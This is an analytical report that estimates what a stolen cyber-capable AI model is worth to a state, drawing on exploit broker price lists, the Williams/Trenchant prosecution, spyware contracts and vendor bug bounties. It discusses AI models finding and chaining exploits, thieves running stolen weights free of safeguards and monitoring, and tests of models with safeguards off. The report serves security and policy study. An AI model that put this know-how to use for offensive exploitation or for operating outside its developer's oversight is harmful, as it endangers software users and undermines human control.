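# Valuing a cyber-capable AI model with exploit prices and zero-day lifespan data

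## Zero-days, exploits, model weights and the valuation question

A cyber-capable AI model can find unknown flaws in software and write working code that exploits them. Governments buy such code from private firms, in a trade that *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) describes as a billion-dollar international industry. Because governments pay for this code, one can try to estimate the dollar value of a model that produces it, or of a stolen copy held by a state.

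The question became practical in April 2026, when the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. That week, the technology newsletter Platformer wrote in *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that the incentives to steal the company's model weights (the numbers that encode the model) "just went up significantly". The column did not estimate the size of the increase. An estimate would help a developer decide how much protection the weights deserve.

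### From a flaw to a working break-in

A vulnerability is a mistake in software or hardware that lets someone do something the maker meant to prevent. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control.

Suppose a lock maker has fitted the same front-door lock to a million houses, and a fault in the lock lets a key filed to a certain shape turn it. The fault is the vulnerability, and the filed key is the exploit. Until the maker learns of the fault, it is a zero-day vulnerability, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. Even a careful householder cannot get a repair. Once the maker learns of the fault and posts a replacement part to every customer, the fault becomes an N-day. It is now public and repairable, but the filed key still works on every door whose owner has not fitted the part.

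A software patch reveals the flaw it fixes, because anyone can compare the program before and after the patch and see what changed. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) calls the period in which a fix exists but many machines lack it the "patch gap". The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix, when many machines still lacked it.

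Turning a vulnerability into an exploit takes considerable further work. Carlini and colleagues report that the model found a flaw in FFmpeg, a very widely used video-processing library, that every earlier reviewer and testing tool had missed for 16 years. They think the flaw would be hard to turn into a functioning exploit, so it is probably worth very little to a buyer of exploits. Where a flaw does permit an attack, DeSombre Bernsen writes that the seller must still determine whether the exploit works reliably, whether a failed attempt might alert the target, and whether it works on more than one version of the product. This takes testing, during which the software's maker may find the flaw and patch it. Her interviewees estimate that the whole job takes six to eighteen months of full-time work for a widely used product.

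Modern systems usually have layers of defence, and a single vulnerability often permits only one forbidden action, such as reading a piece of protected memory. Attackers therefore combine several exploits into an exploit chain, which gets them past successive defences until they have the control they want. DeSombre Bernsen writes that chains used to be an option for greater effect, but by 2025 they were often necessary to have any effect on a modern business-grade system. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers were most concerned, in internal testing, by a model that could both turn vulnerabilities into exploits and assemble those exploits into complete attacks.

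The valuation here should count usable exploits, meaning those reliable enough for a state to use against a current, defended target. If the target requires a chain, the whole chain counts as one exploit. Carlini and colleagues, for example, report a browser exploit that joined four vulnerabilities. For a buyer who wants to get into the browser, that is one product, and counting it as four would inflate any valuation. A list of a thousand vulnerabilities may yield many usable exploits or hardly any.

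### Who buys, and why they want secrecy

The Council on Foreign Relations lists several possible buyers for a zero-day: the software's maker, which may pay a reward called a bug bounty, criminal networks, brokers, defence contractors and government agencies. An agency that acquires the flaw must choose whether to reveal it so that the maker can fix it or keep it for spying and sabotage.

The customers who matter for this valuation are intelligence and military agencies. They want to get into systems whose owners patch promptly and do not fall for phishing emails. DeSombre Bernsen argues that an agency will probably need a zero-day or some other custom-made tool to do this. Some agencies build their own tools, but many buy them. Google attributed about half of the zero-days it saw attackers use in 2023 and 2024 to commercial vendors with government customers, though that share covers only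 detected exploits.

Few sellers can contact a spy agency directly. Those without former colleagues in government mostly sell to an exploit broker, a firm that buys from researchers and resells, largely to governments. The exploit may pass through several brokers, each adding a mark-up. The agency that finally buys it often does not know who found the flaw, and the finder does not know how many governments now have it.

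Buyers worry a great deal about resale, because an exploit works only until a defender notices it. Each additional holder means more use and more chances of discovery, after which the maker patches the flaw and the exploit stops working for everyone. The trade adapted early on by paying in instalments. According to the NATO Association of Canada, this became the convention because a buyer needed some assurance that the seller would not sell the same exploit again and get it "killed".

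Lillian Ablon of the research organisation RAND, who analysed more than 200 real zero-days with Andy Bogart, gives the strategic version of the argument in Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed*. Publishing a flaw that an adversary does not know about lets the adversary repair its own systems while it keeps any secret flaws it has in reserve, so a state does best to say nothing. But the state can only guess whether the adversary knows. Two researchers can find the same vulnerability independently (rediscovery, or a collision), and DeSombre Bernsen reports that this is happening more often because a handful of large firms make most of the products being searched. When it happens, the buyer has only the seller's word that it was a coincidence and not a second sale. DeSombre Bernsen concludes that governments can almost never be sure that they alone have a capability.

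### What a thief of model weights gets

Training an AI model consists of adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. RAND (2024) singles out the weights for protection because they are the product of everything expensive about a model, including the computing power, the training data and the improvements in method. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both older models. A thief avoids these expenses but still needs computing power to run the stolen model, which is far cheaper than training one, and the architecture, which is the structure into which the weights fit. RAND expects the architecture to be harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights anyway.

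Someone who steals an exploit gets one way into one product. If the owner discovers the theft, it can tell the software's maker, whose patch makes the exploit useless. A stolen cyber-capable model, by contrast, lets the thief find new vulnerabilities and write exploits for targets of their choice. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), a policy brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that states with enough computing power could find vulnerabilities on demand in the particular software a target runs, instead of keeping a stockpile and hoping that something in it fits.

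The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. On the developer's own service, safeguards refuse certain requests and staff watch for abuse. Neither protection applies to a copy on someone else's machines, which is why RAND stresses that a thief could use the model without restrictions or monitoring. This matters even for models that anyone may pay to use. Xiao and colleagues tested Anthropic's public models with the safeguards turned off and found that some could build working exploits from published patches. The developer also cannot recall a copied model by issuing a patch. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly.

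Stolen weights do lose value, but in a different way, as other developers catch up. The lead time is how long it takes before the thief could have had an equally good model without stealing anything.

### The calculation

These pieces give the valuation in its simplest form. The worth of a stolen model to a state is roughly the number of usable exploits it yields in a year, times what each is worth after subtracting the cost of making it, times the lead time in years:

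$$V \approx N \times (w - c) \times T$$

Here *N* is the number of usable exploits per year, *w* is the value of one exploit to the state, *c* is the cost of producing it (computing power, and the people who test and finish it) and *T* is the lead time in years. In an example with invented numbers, a model that yields 20 usable exploits a year, each worth $1 million and costing $200,000 to produce, with a lead of half a year, would be worth 20 × $0.8 million × 0.5, or $8 million. The cost of the theft would be subtracted from that figure.

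None of the inputs is well known. The public evidence for *N* comes mostly from the developer. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it could not describe most of the vulnerabilities it had found because over 99% were still unpatched. The market that would reveal *w* is secret by design. Computing has a public price, so *c* looks easier to estimate, but someone still has to do the testing that separates a demonstration from a usable exploit.

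The available estimates of *T* are short. IAPS put Chinese AI models about seven months behind American ones. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer in April 2026 that models whose weights anyone can download would need "something like six months" to match the leading ones at finding bugs. These figures make *T* about 0.5 or 0.6 in the formula. But the IAPS figure is a lag in general ability, while Stamos was guessing about one skill, and finding bugs is only the first part of making a usable exploit. *T* also depends on who steals the weights and when. A state with strong AI developers of its own gains less time than a state with none, and one that steals the weights three months after the model appears has already lost three months of the lead.

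Multiplying the factors also assumes they are independent, but *N* and *w* are not. IAPS notes that if automated discovery spreads, individual zero-days may hold less strategic value, because more actors will find the same flaws on their own. Additional exploits would also be worth less to a state that was the only one using its stolen model, since a second way into the same phone is mostly insurance against losing the first. If output in the invented example doubles to 40 exploits a year and the worth of each halves to $500,000, while the cost stays the same, the margin shrinks from $800,000 to $300,000. The total is then 40 × $0.3 million × 0.5, or $6 million, a quarter less than before.

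The need to chain exploits can have the opposite effect. An exploit that defeats one layer of defence may be useless until its owner has a compatible exploit for the next layer. A state with more exploits can assemble more complete chains, so up to some point, producing more exploits may raise the value of each one. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by type of target.

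### Price, worth and damage

In the formula, *w* is an exploit's worth to the state that holds it. This is easily confused with the exploit's market price or the damage its use does to victims. A recent criminal case includes figures, or at least claims, for quantities close to all three.

Peter Williams was general manager at Trenchant, a defence contractor that sells exploits and other hacking tools exclusively to the US government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia put the price at up to $4 million under his contracts and said he received $1.3 million (*Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*). The newsletter Zero Day reports that Trenchant lost about $35 million on some of the tools, more than 25 times what Williams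 received for all of them (*Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*). Prosecutors said the tools would have given Russia access to millions of devices, but they put no dollar figure on that damage.

The $35 million is an imperfect measure of what the exploits are worth to a state, since Trenchant sells exploits and does not spy with them. The $1.3 million may also be a poor guide to normal prices, because a man selling his employer's secrets to a foreign broker cannot shop around. Still, the gap between the two figures is wide enough to warrant caution in estimating any of these quantities from another.

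An exploit's price is loosely connected to its worth. A state that buys an exploit presumably thinks it is worth at least what it paid, so the price is a minimum for its worth to that buyer. That minimum does not apply to a stolen model's whole output. If the state would have bought those exploits anyway, the theft saves it the price. If nobody would sell it such exploits, they may be worth much more to it than what other buyers pay. But a state that used to buy five exploits a year and now has a model that makes two hundred has not saved the price of two hundred.

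The damage an exploit does is even more loosely connected to its price. When WannaCry struck, the flaw it used was public and a patch had been out for two months, so nobody could have sold the flaw as a secret. Yet IAPS lists the attack among the most damaging of the past decade, and Xiao and colleagues attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to N-days. Conversely, an exploit that lets a state secretly read one minister's messages may be worth a fortune to that state and do the rest of the public no noticeable harm.

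The three quantities matter in different ways to a developer deciding how to guard its weights. Worth to the holder affects how hard a state will try to steal the weights, and therefore which of RAND's five security levels might be enough. Each successive level is meant to stop a stronger class of attacker. Damage affects how much everyone else should want the theft to fail. States do not publish what an exploit is worth to them, so outsiders estimating *w* have to start from prices, some of which become public.

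## What buyers pay for exploits

Two kinds of exploit price become public. The list price is the most a broker publicly offers for a class of exploit. The realised price is what a buyer actually paid, and it becomes public less often, through a leak, a prosecution or a reporter's source. List prices go as high as $20 million, but most documented payments for single exploits are between about $40,000 and $1 million, so a valuation that uses the wrong kind of price could be off by a factor of ten or more.

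### Which prices to trust

Court records are the best evidence of prices, because the other side can contest them and lying carries penalties. But a figure in a court file can still be one man's guess, as was the largest number in the Williams case. Leaked contracts and invoices are nearly as good, because the people who wrote them meant to act on them and didn't expect outsiders to read them. Government statements tend to be reliable about totals but rarely give the price of a single item. The reliability of press reports depends on their sources.

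Broker price lists are the weakest of these because they are advertisements aimed at sellers. A high maximum attracts researchers but commits the broker to little, since the broker decides which submissions earn it. Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, announced payouts "from USD 10,000 to USD 9 million" in terms reproduced by Security Affairs. A broker may buy most exploits at prices nearer the bottom of such a range than the top.

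This ranking roughly follows *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of about 150 prices going back to 2007. Many older prices are easiest to find there, but the leaked documents and newspaper reports it cites deserve more trust than its summaries of them. It credits AI research agents as its main contributors, and it dates Williams's sentencing to October 2025, when he had only pleaded guilty. The compilation correctly notes that the public record consists largely of deals that failed to stay secret. Deals that did stay secret may have had quite different prices.

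### What the money buys

The target accounts for much of the variation in price. Trend Micro's *Edge Under Siege*, an analysis of attacks on firewalls and other devices at the edge of company networks, includes a survey of brokers' public price lists in early 2026. One broker, Crowdfense, offered $5 million to $7 million for a zero-click exploit chain against an iPhone, which requires no action from the victim, and $2.5 million to $3.5 million for a chain against the phone's Safari browser that requires one click. On desktop computers, it offered $1.5 million for a chain against Chrome and $300,000 for one against Firefox. It offered $100,000 for an exploit that turns limited access to a Windows machine into full control, and the same for one that runs an attacker's code on a Cisco or Fortinet firewall. The top price for an iPhone chain was 70 times the price for a firewall exploit.

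Comparisons like these mix several attributes together. A few cases come closer to isolating one:

- **User interaction.** In March 2025 the Russian broker Operation Zero offered up to $500,000 for a one-click exploit against the messaging app Telegram and up to $1.5 million for a zero-click one, according to the compilation. Removing the click tripled the offer.
- **Reliability.** The security researcher Charlie Miller had an offer of $80,000 from a US agency for a Linux exploit, on condition that it worked on one particular version of Linux. He settled for $50,000 without the condition. In effect he paid $30,000 to pass the risk of failure to the buyer.
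- **Exclusivity.** A seller on a criminal forum in 2024 asked half a bitcoin for a copy of a firewall exploit and a whole bitcoin for exclusive rights to it. This was an asking price, and nobody knows whether anyone paid it.
- **Persistence.** Some exploits lose their hold when the phone restarts. Intellexa, which sells the spyware Predator, charged about €3 million extra for infections that survive, again according to the compilation.

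Miller's case also shows how much the price can depend on the buyer. Another agency offered him $10,000 for the same exploit, an eighth of the first agency's offer.

Sellers may also charge for support. An update to the target can break an exploit without fixing the flaw it uses, and the buyer then needs someone to repair the exploit. A thief who has stolen a capable model might be able to use it for these repairs, rather than having to find a person who can make them, as the thief of a single exploit would.

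The low price of firewall exploits is harder to explain by their value. Trend Micro argues that the market underprices them relative to the access they give. Its example is Ivanti Connect Secure, a device that lets employees log in to company networks remotely. About 33,000 are installed worldwide, mostly in companies and governments, and breaking into one gives an attacker immediate access to the network behind it. Trend Micro cites campaigns in which attackers used one such exploit against hundreds of victims. The company sells security products and buys vulnerabilities itself, so it knows the market well but also has an interest in making the threat sound serious.

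A plausible explanation is that the price follows the difficulty of making the exploit. If many researchers can break into a firewall, they undercut one another, and the buyer gets valuable access cheaply. An iPhone chain may cost 70 times as much without being 70 times as useful to a spy agency. This makes it hard to estimate *w*, the worth of one exploit to the state, from prices. A model that produced mainly firewall exploits would be valued low at list prices but might still be extremely useful to whoever stole it.

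### List prices since 2015

Zerodium, founded by people from the French exploit seller Vupen, was the first company to publish a full price chart, according to Trend Micro. The Hacker News (2016) reports that Zerodium offered $500,000 for a remote takeover of an iPhone, raised this to $1 million for a contest in 2015, lowered it again, and then tripled it to $1.5 million in September 2016. Three years later, SecurityWeek's *Zerodium Offers Up to $2.5 Million for Android Exploits* reported that Zerodium was offering more for Android exploits than for iPhone exploits for the first time. By then Crowdfense had entered the market with offers of up to $3 million, according to Cyber Defense Magazine's *Vulnerability research hub Crowdfense is willing to pay $3 Million* (2019).

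The largest offer came from Operation Zero, which announced in September 2023 that it would pay $20 million for Android and iOS exploits (SecurityWeek, *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits*). Crowdfense published its current prices in 2024, and 9to5Mac summarised them.

| Date | Broker | iPhone, maximum | Android, maximum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
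| 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 ($1 million in a contest) | $100,000 | The Hacker News; Android from the compilation |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million | not given | The Hacker News |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million | $3 million | Cyber Defense Magazine |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | $2.5 million | SecurityWeek |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million | $20 million | SecurityWeek |
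| 2024 | Crowdfense | $5–7 million | $5 million | 9to5Mac |
| Early 2026 | Crowdfense | $5–7 million | $5 million | Trend Micro |

The rows do not all describe the same product. Zerodium's 2019 offers were for zero-click chains with persistence, which is a stricter requirement than a remote takeover. The two Crowdfense offers, from 2019 and 2024, are the most comparable, and the iPhone price roughly doubled between them. Crowdfense's highest offer in 2024 was $9 million for a zero-click chain delivered by text or multimedia message, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*.

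The usual explanation for the rise is that phones became harder to break into. 9to5Mac, citing TechCrunch, attributes Crowdfense's increases to better security at Apple and Google and to faster patching. Zerodium gave a similar reason for its Android increase in 2019, saying that full exploit chains had become very hard and slow to develop (Security Affairs, 2019). If this explanation is right, the price lists mostly track the cost of making an exploit, which a capable AI model might reduce.

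Supply also affects prices, and a price list can be slow to reflect it. In May 2020 Zerodium stopped buying some iPhone exploits because it had received too many, according to *Zerodium Temporarily Stops Purchasing iOS Exploits Due to High Number of Submissions* (2020), an unsigned news item. Zerodium normally offered $100,000 to $2 million for a working iPhone exploit, but a researcher with one of the surplus exploits could not have sold it to Zerodium that month.

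Outdated lists can also understate what buyers pay. Sergey Zelenyuk, who runs Operation Zero, told TechCrunch in 2023 that Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably paying more than their outdated lists showed. He had an obvious reason to make his own offer seem normal, but Crowdfense did raise its prices the next year. Trend Micro consulted the current Crowdfense list on 4 April 2026, the month in which Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the list doesn't include any effect such models have since had on prices.

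The $20 million offer needs particular caution. Operation Zero said it was responding to high demand. 9to5Mac notes that the war in Ukraine and the resulting sanctions may discourage people from dealing with a Russian firm, so part of the price may be compensation for legal risk. The compilation reports that Operation Zero reduced the offer to $2.5 million in August 2025, but the TechCrunch article it cites is about a new startup offering $20 million, so the reduction needs checking.

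The compilation puts Zerodium's spending around 2019 at $1 million to $3 million a month. If that is right, one Android chain at the maximum price of $2.5 million would have used up most or all of a month's spending, so Zerodium must have bought few exploits at that price or spread the payments out.

Of the three brokers in the table, only Crowdfense clearly had a live public price list in 2026. Trend Micro treats Zerodium's prices as historical, and ForkLog says Zerodium fell behind richer rivals while faster updates from Apple and Google shortened the useful life of exploits. A Chinese list from the Nvwa project has also gone offline. Trend Micro says regulatory changes have hidden most Chinese buying programmes from the public, though the buying may well continue.

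The US Treasury and State Departments announced sanctions against Operation Zero on 24 February 2026, in the first use of a law against the theft of American trade secrets, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero-Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions cover Zelenyuk, his company and several associates. Zero Day reports that they also cover Advance Security Solutions, another exploit broker, which operates in the UAE and Uzbekistan. It is unclear whether Operation Zero still buys exploits. The sanctions make it riskier for people outside Russia to sell to the firm, but they do not stop Russian researchers from selling to it or Russian agencies from buying from it.

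### What buyers have actually paid

The best-known payment for a phone exploit is the $900,000 the FBI reportedly paid in 2016 to get into the iPhone of a man who carried out a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California. The compilation takes the figure from a 2021 Washington Post report. The seller was Azimuth Security, an Australian firm that later became part of Trenchant, the contractor Williams stole from.

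The FBI had the phone and needed a way past the passcode. Spy agencies usually have a much harder task, because they want to break into a phone remotely without its owner noticing. Zerodium's list price for a remote iPhone takeover was then $500,000, yet the FBI apparently paid nearly twice that for a less powerful tool, presumably because it needed that tool for that phone and could not wait. Urgent buyers may therefore pay more than the advertised maximum.

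Smaller sales appear in the emails of Hacking Team, an Italian spyware maker whose internal files leaked in 2015. The compilation, which draws on an analysis by researcher Vlad Tsyrklevich, lists three non-exclusive exploits for Adobe Flash, then a widely used browser plug-in, that Hacking Team bought from one Russian seller for $45,000, $40,000 and $39,000. An exclusive exploit for Adobe's PDF reader cost $80,500, down from an asking price of $100,000. An exclusive exploit that gave full control of a Windows machine cost $95,000, down from $150,000.

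Those two negotiations ended at about 80% and 63% of the seller's asking price. The compilation suggests that brokers generally pay 30% to 70% of their advertised maximum, a rule it attributes to a 2022 paper by Dellago, Simpson and Woods. The Hacking Team discounts cannot confirm this, because they are measured from the seller's asking price and not from a buyer's advertised maximum. There are also exceptions, so no single discount converts a list price into a sale price. Zerodium reportedly paid its 2015 contest prize of $1 million in full. In 2012 a broker known as the Grugq sold an iPhone exploit for $250,000, the top of the range that Forbes published that year. The same Forbes journalist reported both the sale and the range, so the two may not be independent.

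A finder who sells through a broker also receives less than the state pays. The Grugq took a commission of about 15%, and another broker, Maor Shwartz, described commissions of 15% to 17%. A broker that buys exploits outright and resells them can add a larger markup, and may sell the same exploit several times. The state's price is the better starting point for *w*, but most of the figures for exploits record what a finder received.

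The best public clue to a state's total demand is a line in the 2013 US intelligence budget, which Edward Snowden leaked and the Washington Post published. It gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US signals intelligence agency, $25.1 million for covert purchases of software vulnerabilities. The compilation estimates that exploits cost $40,000 to $250,000 each at the time, so this money could buy 100 to 600 of them. A subscription on sale in those years cost $2.5 million a year for about 25 zero-days, or $100,000 each. At that price, the NSA's budget would have bought about 250.

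These estimates come from a budget, and nobody has published the number of exploits the NSA actually bought. The budget line also omits exploits that the agency's own staff made and any that other US agencies bought. At Crowdfense's current maximum price for an iPhone chain, $25.1 million would buy three. If the NSA still buys hundreds of exploits a year, either its budget has grown enormously or most of them cost far less than the most expensive kinds.

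### What a spyware contract prices

Many governments pay a company such as NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the spyware Pegasus, for the ability to get into phones instead of buying exploits. The compilation, citing press reports, gives $32 million for an initial contract with Mexico's attorney general's office in 2014 and $55 million for Saudi Arabia in 2017. The Mexican government later put its agencies' total spending at $61 million over 31 contracts.

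According to a leaked 2016 price list, NSO charged customers $500,000 for installation and $650,000 to target ten iPhones or Android phones, a total of $115,000 per phone. A further 100 phones cost $800,000, or $8,000 each. The additional phones were so much cheaper because NSO could reuse the same exploit with little extra work, though each use adds to the risk that someone discovers it.

The customer pays for software, servers and continued access but never owns the exploit. If Apple patches the flaw, the vendor is largely responsible for finding another way in. Dividing $61 million by some number of exploits would therefore give a meaningless price, because customers may share exploits and each may use many of them. On the seller's side, Hacking Team's accounts likewise show a payment of around $40,000 for a Flash exploit and about €40 million in sales to 70 government clients over twelve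 years.

Reseller mark-ups make the figures even harder to interpret. In 2015, Ghana's communications regulator agreed to pay $8 million for Pegasus through a local company, which was to pay NSO $5.5 million. The reseller's 45% mark-up bought no additional capability.

Spyware contracts are still useful for valuing a stolen model, because they are what some states would realistically use without one. A government that would otherwise rent Pegasus could save the rental fee by using a stolen model, provided it had people who could turn the model's exploits into a working surveillance system. The saving would depend on the contract and have little to do with what a broker would pay for an iPhone exploit chain.

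### The Williams contracts

The prosecution of Peter Williams gives the most detailed recent evidence of what a broker pays. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, bought eight components from him under contracts worth up to $4 million, or up to $500,000 per component on average. Williams received $1.3 million, an average of $162,500 per component. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) and *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reconstruct the prices from court documents and show that they varied widely.

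Prosecutors never said what software the tools attacked and called them only Items 1 to 8. Williams sold Item 1 in 2022 for $240,000. He contracted to sell Item 2 for $2 million in December 2023 and Item 8 for $500,000 in June 2025. These three total $2.74 million, which leaves about $1.26 million for the other five, or roughly $250,000 each. The Item 2 contract made up half of the roughly $4 million total, so a typical item was worth much less than the average of about $500,000.

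The contracts generally promised a first payment once the buyer confirmed that the code worked, and further payments if it kept working. For Item 8, Williams was to receive $300,000 at first and then two payments of $100,000. In another deal, he agreed to at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. He could also earn more by updating a tool after the target's maker released a patch.

Staged payment makes the contract price a maximum. If *U* is the first payment, *I* is each later instalment and *s* is the chance that the exploit still works when that instalment falls due, the expected payment is

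$$E = U + s_1 I_1 + s_2 I_2 + \dots$$

Suppose that both later payments for Item 8 depended on the exploit still working, and that the chances of this were 90% for the first and 80% for the second (invented figures). The expected payment would be $300,000 + $90,000 + $80,000, or $470,000, which is $30,000 below the contract price. These terms would shift some of the risk of a patch from the buyer to the seller. Contract prices can therefore overstate what sellers expect to receive, since the later instalments may never be paid.

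Williams received $1.3 million of the $4 million he was promised, partly because FBI agents confronted him on 6 August 2025, when he had received only the first payment for Item 8 and the final one was due in September. Promised payments that never fell due presumably explain much of the remaining gap. The $1.3 million may also be incomplete, since Zero Day notes that the court documents describe upfront payments "in excess of" that amount and do not give a full total.

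These payments are not directly comparable with Operation Zero's $20 million offer. The compilation's claim that the advertised maximum was 124 times what the broker actually paid per exploit comes from comparing them. The offer was for a full chain against a phone, whereas Williams sold components, which may each have been only part of a chain. Crowdfense, for one, says it prices partial chains in proportion. Some of Williams's sales also came before the offer.

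The public record allows a fair comparison only for Item 2. According to the court document, the item's $2 million price "was consistent with a public bug bounty" that the buyer had advertised in September 2023. News reports disagree about what that advertisement offered. SecurityWeek reported that Operation Zero had raised its payments from $200,000 to $20 million, while Zero Day describes new prices between $200,000 and $20 million. The contract fits the second account better, since $2 million is within that range. On this evidence, the buyer agreed to pay about what it had advertised for that kind of item.

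If Williams received $1.3 million in total, including $300,000 for Item 8, he received at most $1 million for Item 2, even if the other six items earned him nothing. The contract price for Item 2 matched the list price, but he was therefore paid at most half of it.

Williams's prices may not be representative of what other sellers receive. He used a false name and may have had no way to prove where the code came from. He also couldn't offer true exclusivity, because Trenchant still had the tools and could sell them to its own customers. Both facts should have lowered his price. And because he had stolen the tools, he could accept less than they cost to develop. But prosecutors say he chose Operation Zero because it paid the highest rate on the open market, so he had some choice of buyer.

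The price of the first sale also doesn't show what all the eventual users paid. Williams learned that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to Operation Zero, and he kept selling. If Operation Zero resold a component to several customers, its revenue could have far exceeded the $240,000 or $500,000 on Williams's contract. No public document gives the resale prices.

### Where the $35 million came from

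The $35 million that Trenchant supposedly lost began as an estimate by one executive, Williams. He told FBI agents that Items 1 and 3, two of the eight tools, were alone worth about that much, which Zero Day interprets as revenue that Trenchant might have lost. He gave no public account of how he reached the figure. Zero Day's later reporting appears to place the remark in a July 2025 interview, when Williams was still pretending to help the investigation, but an earlier article placed it after agents had confronted him.

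Officials then used the $35 million figure in several senses. When Williams pleaded guilty, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* quoted one official who called it the company's loss and another who treated it as the value of what Williams had stolen and resold. Bloomberg Government's *Hacking Firm Boss Pleads Guilty to Stealing, Selling Secrets* (2025) likewise reported "$35 million in trade secrets". At sentencing, the Justice Department's Office of Public Affairs described a $35 million loss that Williams had admitted causing. Readers could easily conclude from these statements that someone had appraised the eight tools, or even that Operation Zero had paid $35 million for them.

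The $35 million figure could make sense as an estimate of lost revenue. Trenchant could sell the same tool to agencies in five allied countries, maintain it and keep charging for it. If Items 1 and 3 were equally valuable, each would have been worth $17.5 million in revenue, or $3.5 million per country. Operation Zero paid for a copy of the code from a stranger, while Trenchant's customers paid for a supported product from a company they trusted. These differences could explain why Item 1 is included in the $35 million estimate but priced at $240,000 in a contract.

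Prosecutors asked the court to make Williams repay the full $35 million. Trenchant and its parent company submitted an account of the damage under seal, and Williams's lawyer complained that the defence had received a summary of the losses only the day before sentencing. Zero Day reported that the court cancelled a closed hearing on the arguments, scheduled for May 2026, and ordered Williams to pay the two companies $10 million on top of the $1.3 million in restitution Williams already owed.

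No public document explains how the court arrived at $10 million, and the cancelled hearing may mean the parties negotiated it. Divided evenly among the eight tools, the $10 million comes to $1.25 million each. That is two and a half times the average price in Williams's contracts and about a fourteenth of the $17.5 million that his own estimate implied for Items 1 and 3.

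## What vendors pay for reported bugs

A researcher who finds a flaw can also report it to the software's vendor and claim a bug bounty. Vendors publish their bounty rates and yearly totals, so these payments are much easier to study than sales to spy agencies. Several vendors also revised their programmes in 2026, as people using AI sent them many more reports. Those revisions are the best public evidence of how prices change when AI raises the supply of bugs, although what vendors buy differs somewhat from what states want.

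### What a bounty buys

A vendor pays for a report that lets its engineers reproduce a flaw and fix it. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) points out that a bounty usually rewards disclosure and enough evidence to act on, and does not pay for exclusive access or stealth. The vendor has no use for exclusivity, because its patch removes the flaw for everyone who installs it. It has more reason to pay for the report if others, such as intelligence agencies, already hold an exploit for the flaw.

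The researcher also has no duty to keep the exploit working through later updates, a service for which Williams was to receive $10,000 a month. The flaw does not stay secret either. Google has made public old reports of ways to bypass a barrier around Chrome's JavaScript engine so that other researchers can learn from them, according to the *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*.

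An exploit sold for offence comes with more than this, so it should cost more. A researcher who could collect $100,000 from Google has no obvious reason to accept $50,000 from a broker, which makes the bounty look like a lower bound on the broker's price. But the researcher can't be sure of collecting the bounty. Let *B* be the published bounty, *p* the chance that the vendor pays it, and *r* the extra money the researcher wants for the legal risk of dealing with a broker. The researcher will sell to the broker only if the expected payment *P* satisfies

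$$P \ge pB + r$$

In a hypothetical example, a $2 million bounty with a 60% chance of being collected is worth $1.2 million, and adding $300,000 for legal risk gives a floor of $1.5 million, below the advertised bounty.

Duplicate reports are one reason *p* is less than 1. Google's Android rules offer money for "novel" vulnerabilities, so the second researcher to find a flaw may earn nothing. An attacker might still pay for the flaw during the patch gap.

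Vendors can also turn a report away. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (August 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the security startup Bynario used ChatGPT to find more than 50 macOS bugs in three weeks. Bynario had an exploit that could give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac, but could not submit it because the firm had reached Apple's limit on open reports. Apple has since contacted Bynario and is reviewing its submissions. Pesoli and Cavallaro both work for Bynario, so they are not neutral observers of bounty programmes. Another researcher, known as Chaotic Eclipse, accuses Microsoft of ignoring reports and withholding rewards, according to iXBT's *Microsoft выплатила $20 млн за уязвимости за год* (2026). The researcher published several zero-days before Microsoft had fixed them, giving up the chance to sell them while they were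 still secret.

Legal risk further complicates the bound, since sanctions such as those on Operation Zero presumably increase *r*. For someone like Williams, *p* was probably close to zero because he could hardly have explained to a vendor where he got the code, so the bounty didn't set a minimum for his price.

Some bounties also go to flaws that no spy agency would want. Apple pays $1,000 for some reports of flaws that it considers to have little effect on users' security. The lower bound makes sense only for working exploits of the kind that agencies buy.

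### What Apple, Google and Microsoft pay

In October 2025 Apple announced that it would double its top award to $2 million, for zero-click exploit chains comparable to the spyware that governments use. Much of the award depends on completing the chain. Apple pays up to $2 million for a zero-click attack that reaches the kernel, the core of the operating system, and up to $350,000 for one that reaches only the ordinary programs running on top. It still pays for separate components that do not link together, but proportionally less.

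Bonuses can more than double the award. Apple may add 50% for a flaw in code that is new in a beta release, and 100% for bypassing the specific protections of Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at high risk of attack. With both bonuses, the award totals $5 million, slightly below the maximum Apple advertises. Apple told reporters that such an award was theoretically possible but unlikely, according to SecurityWeek.

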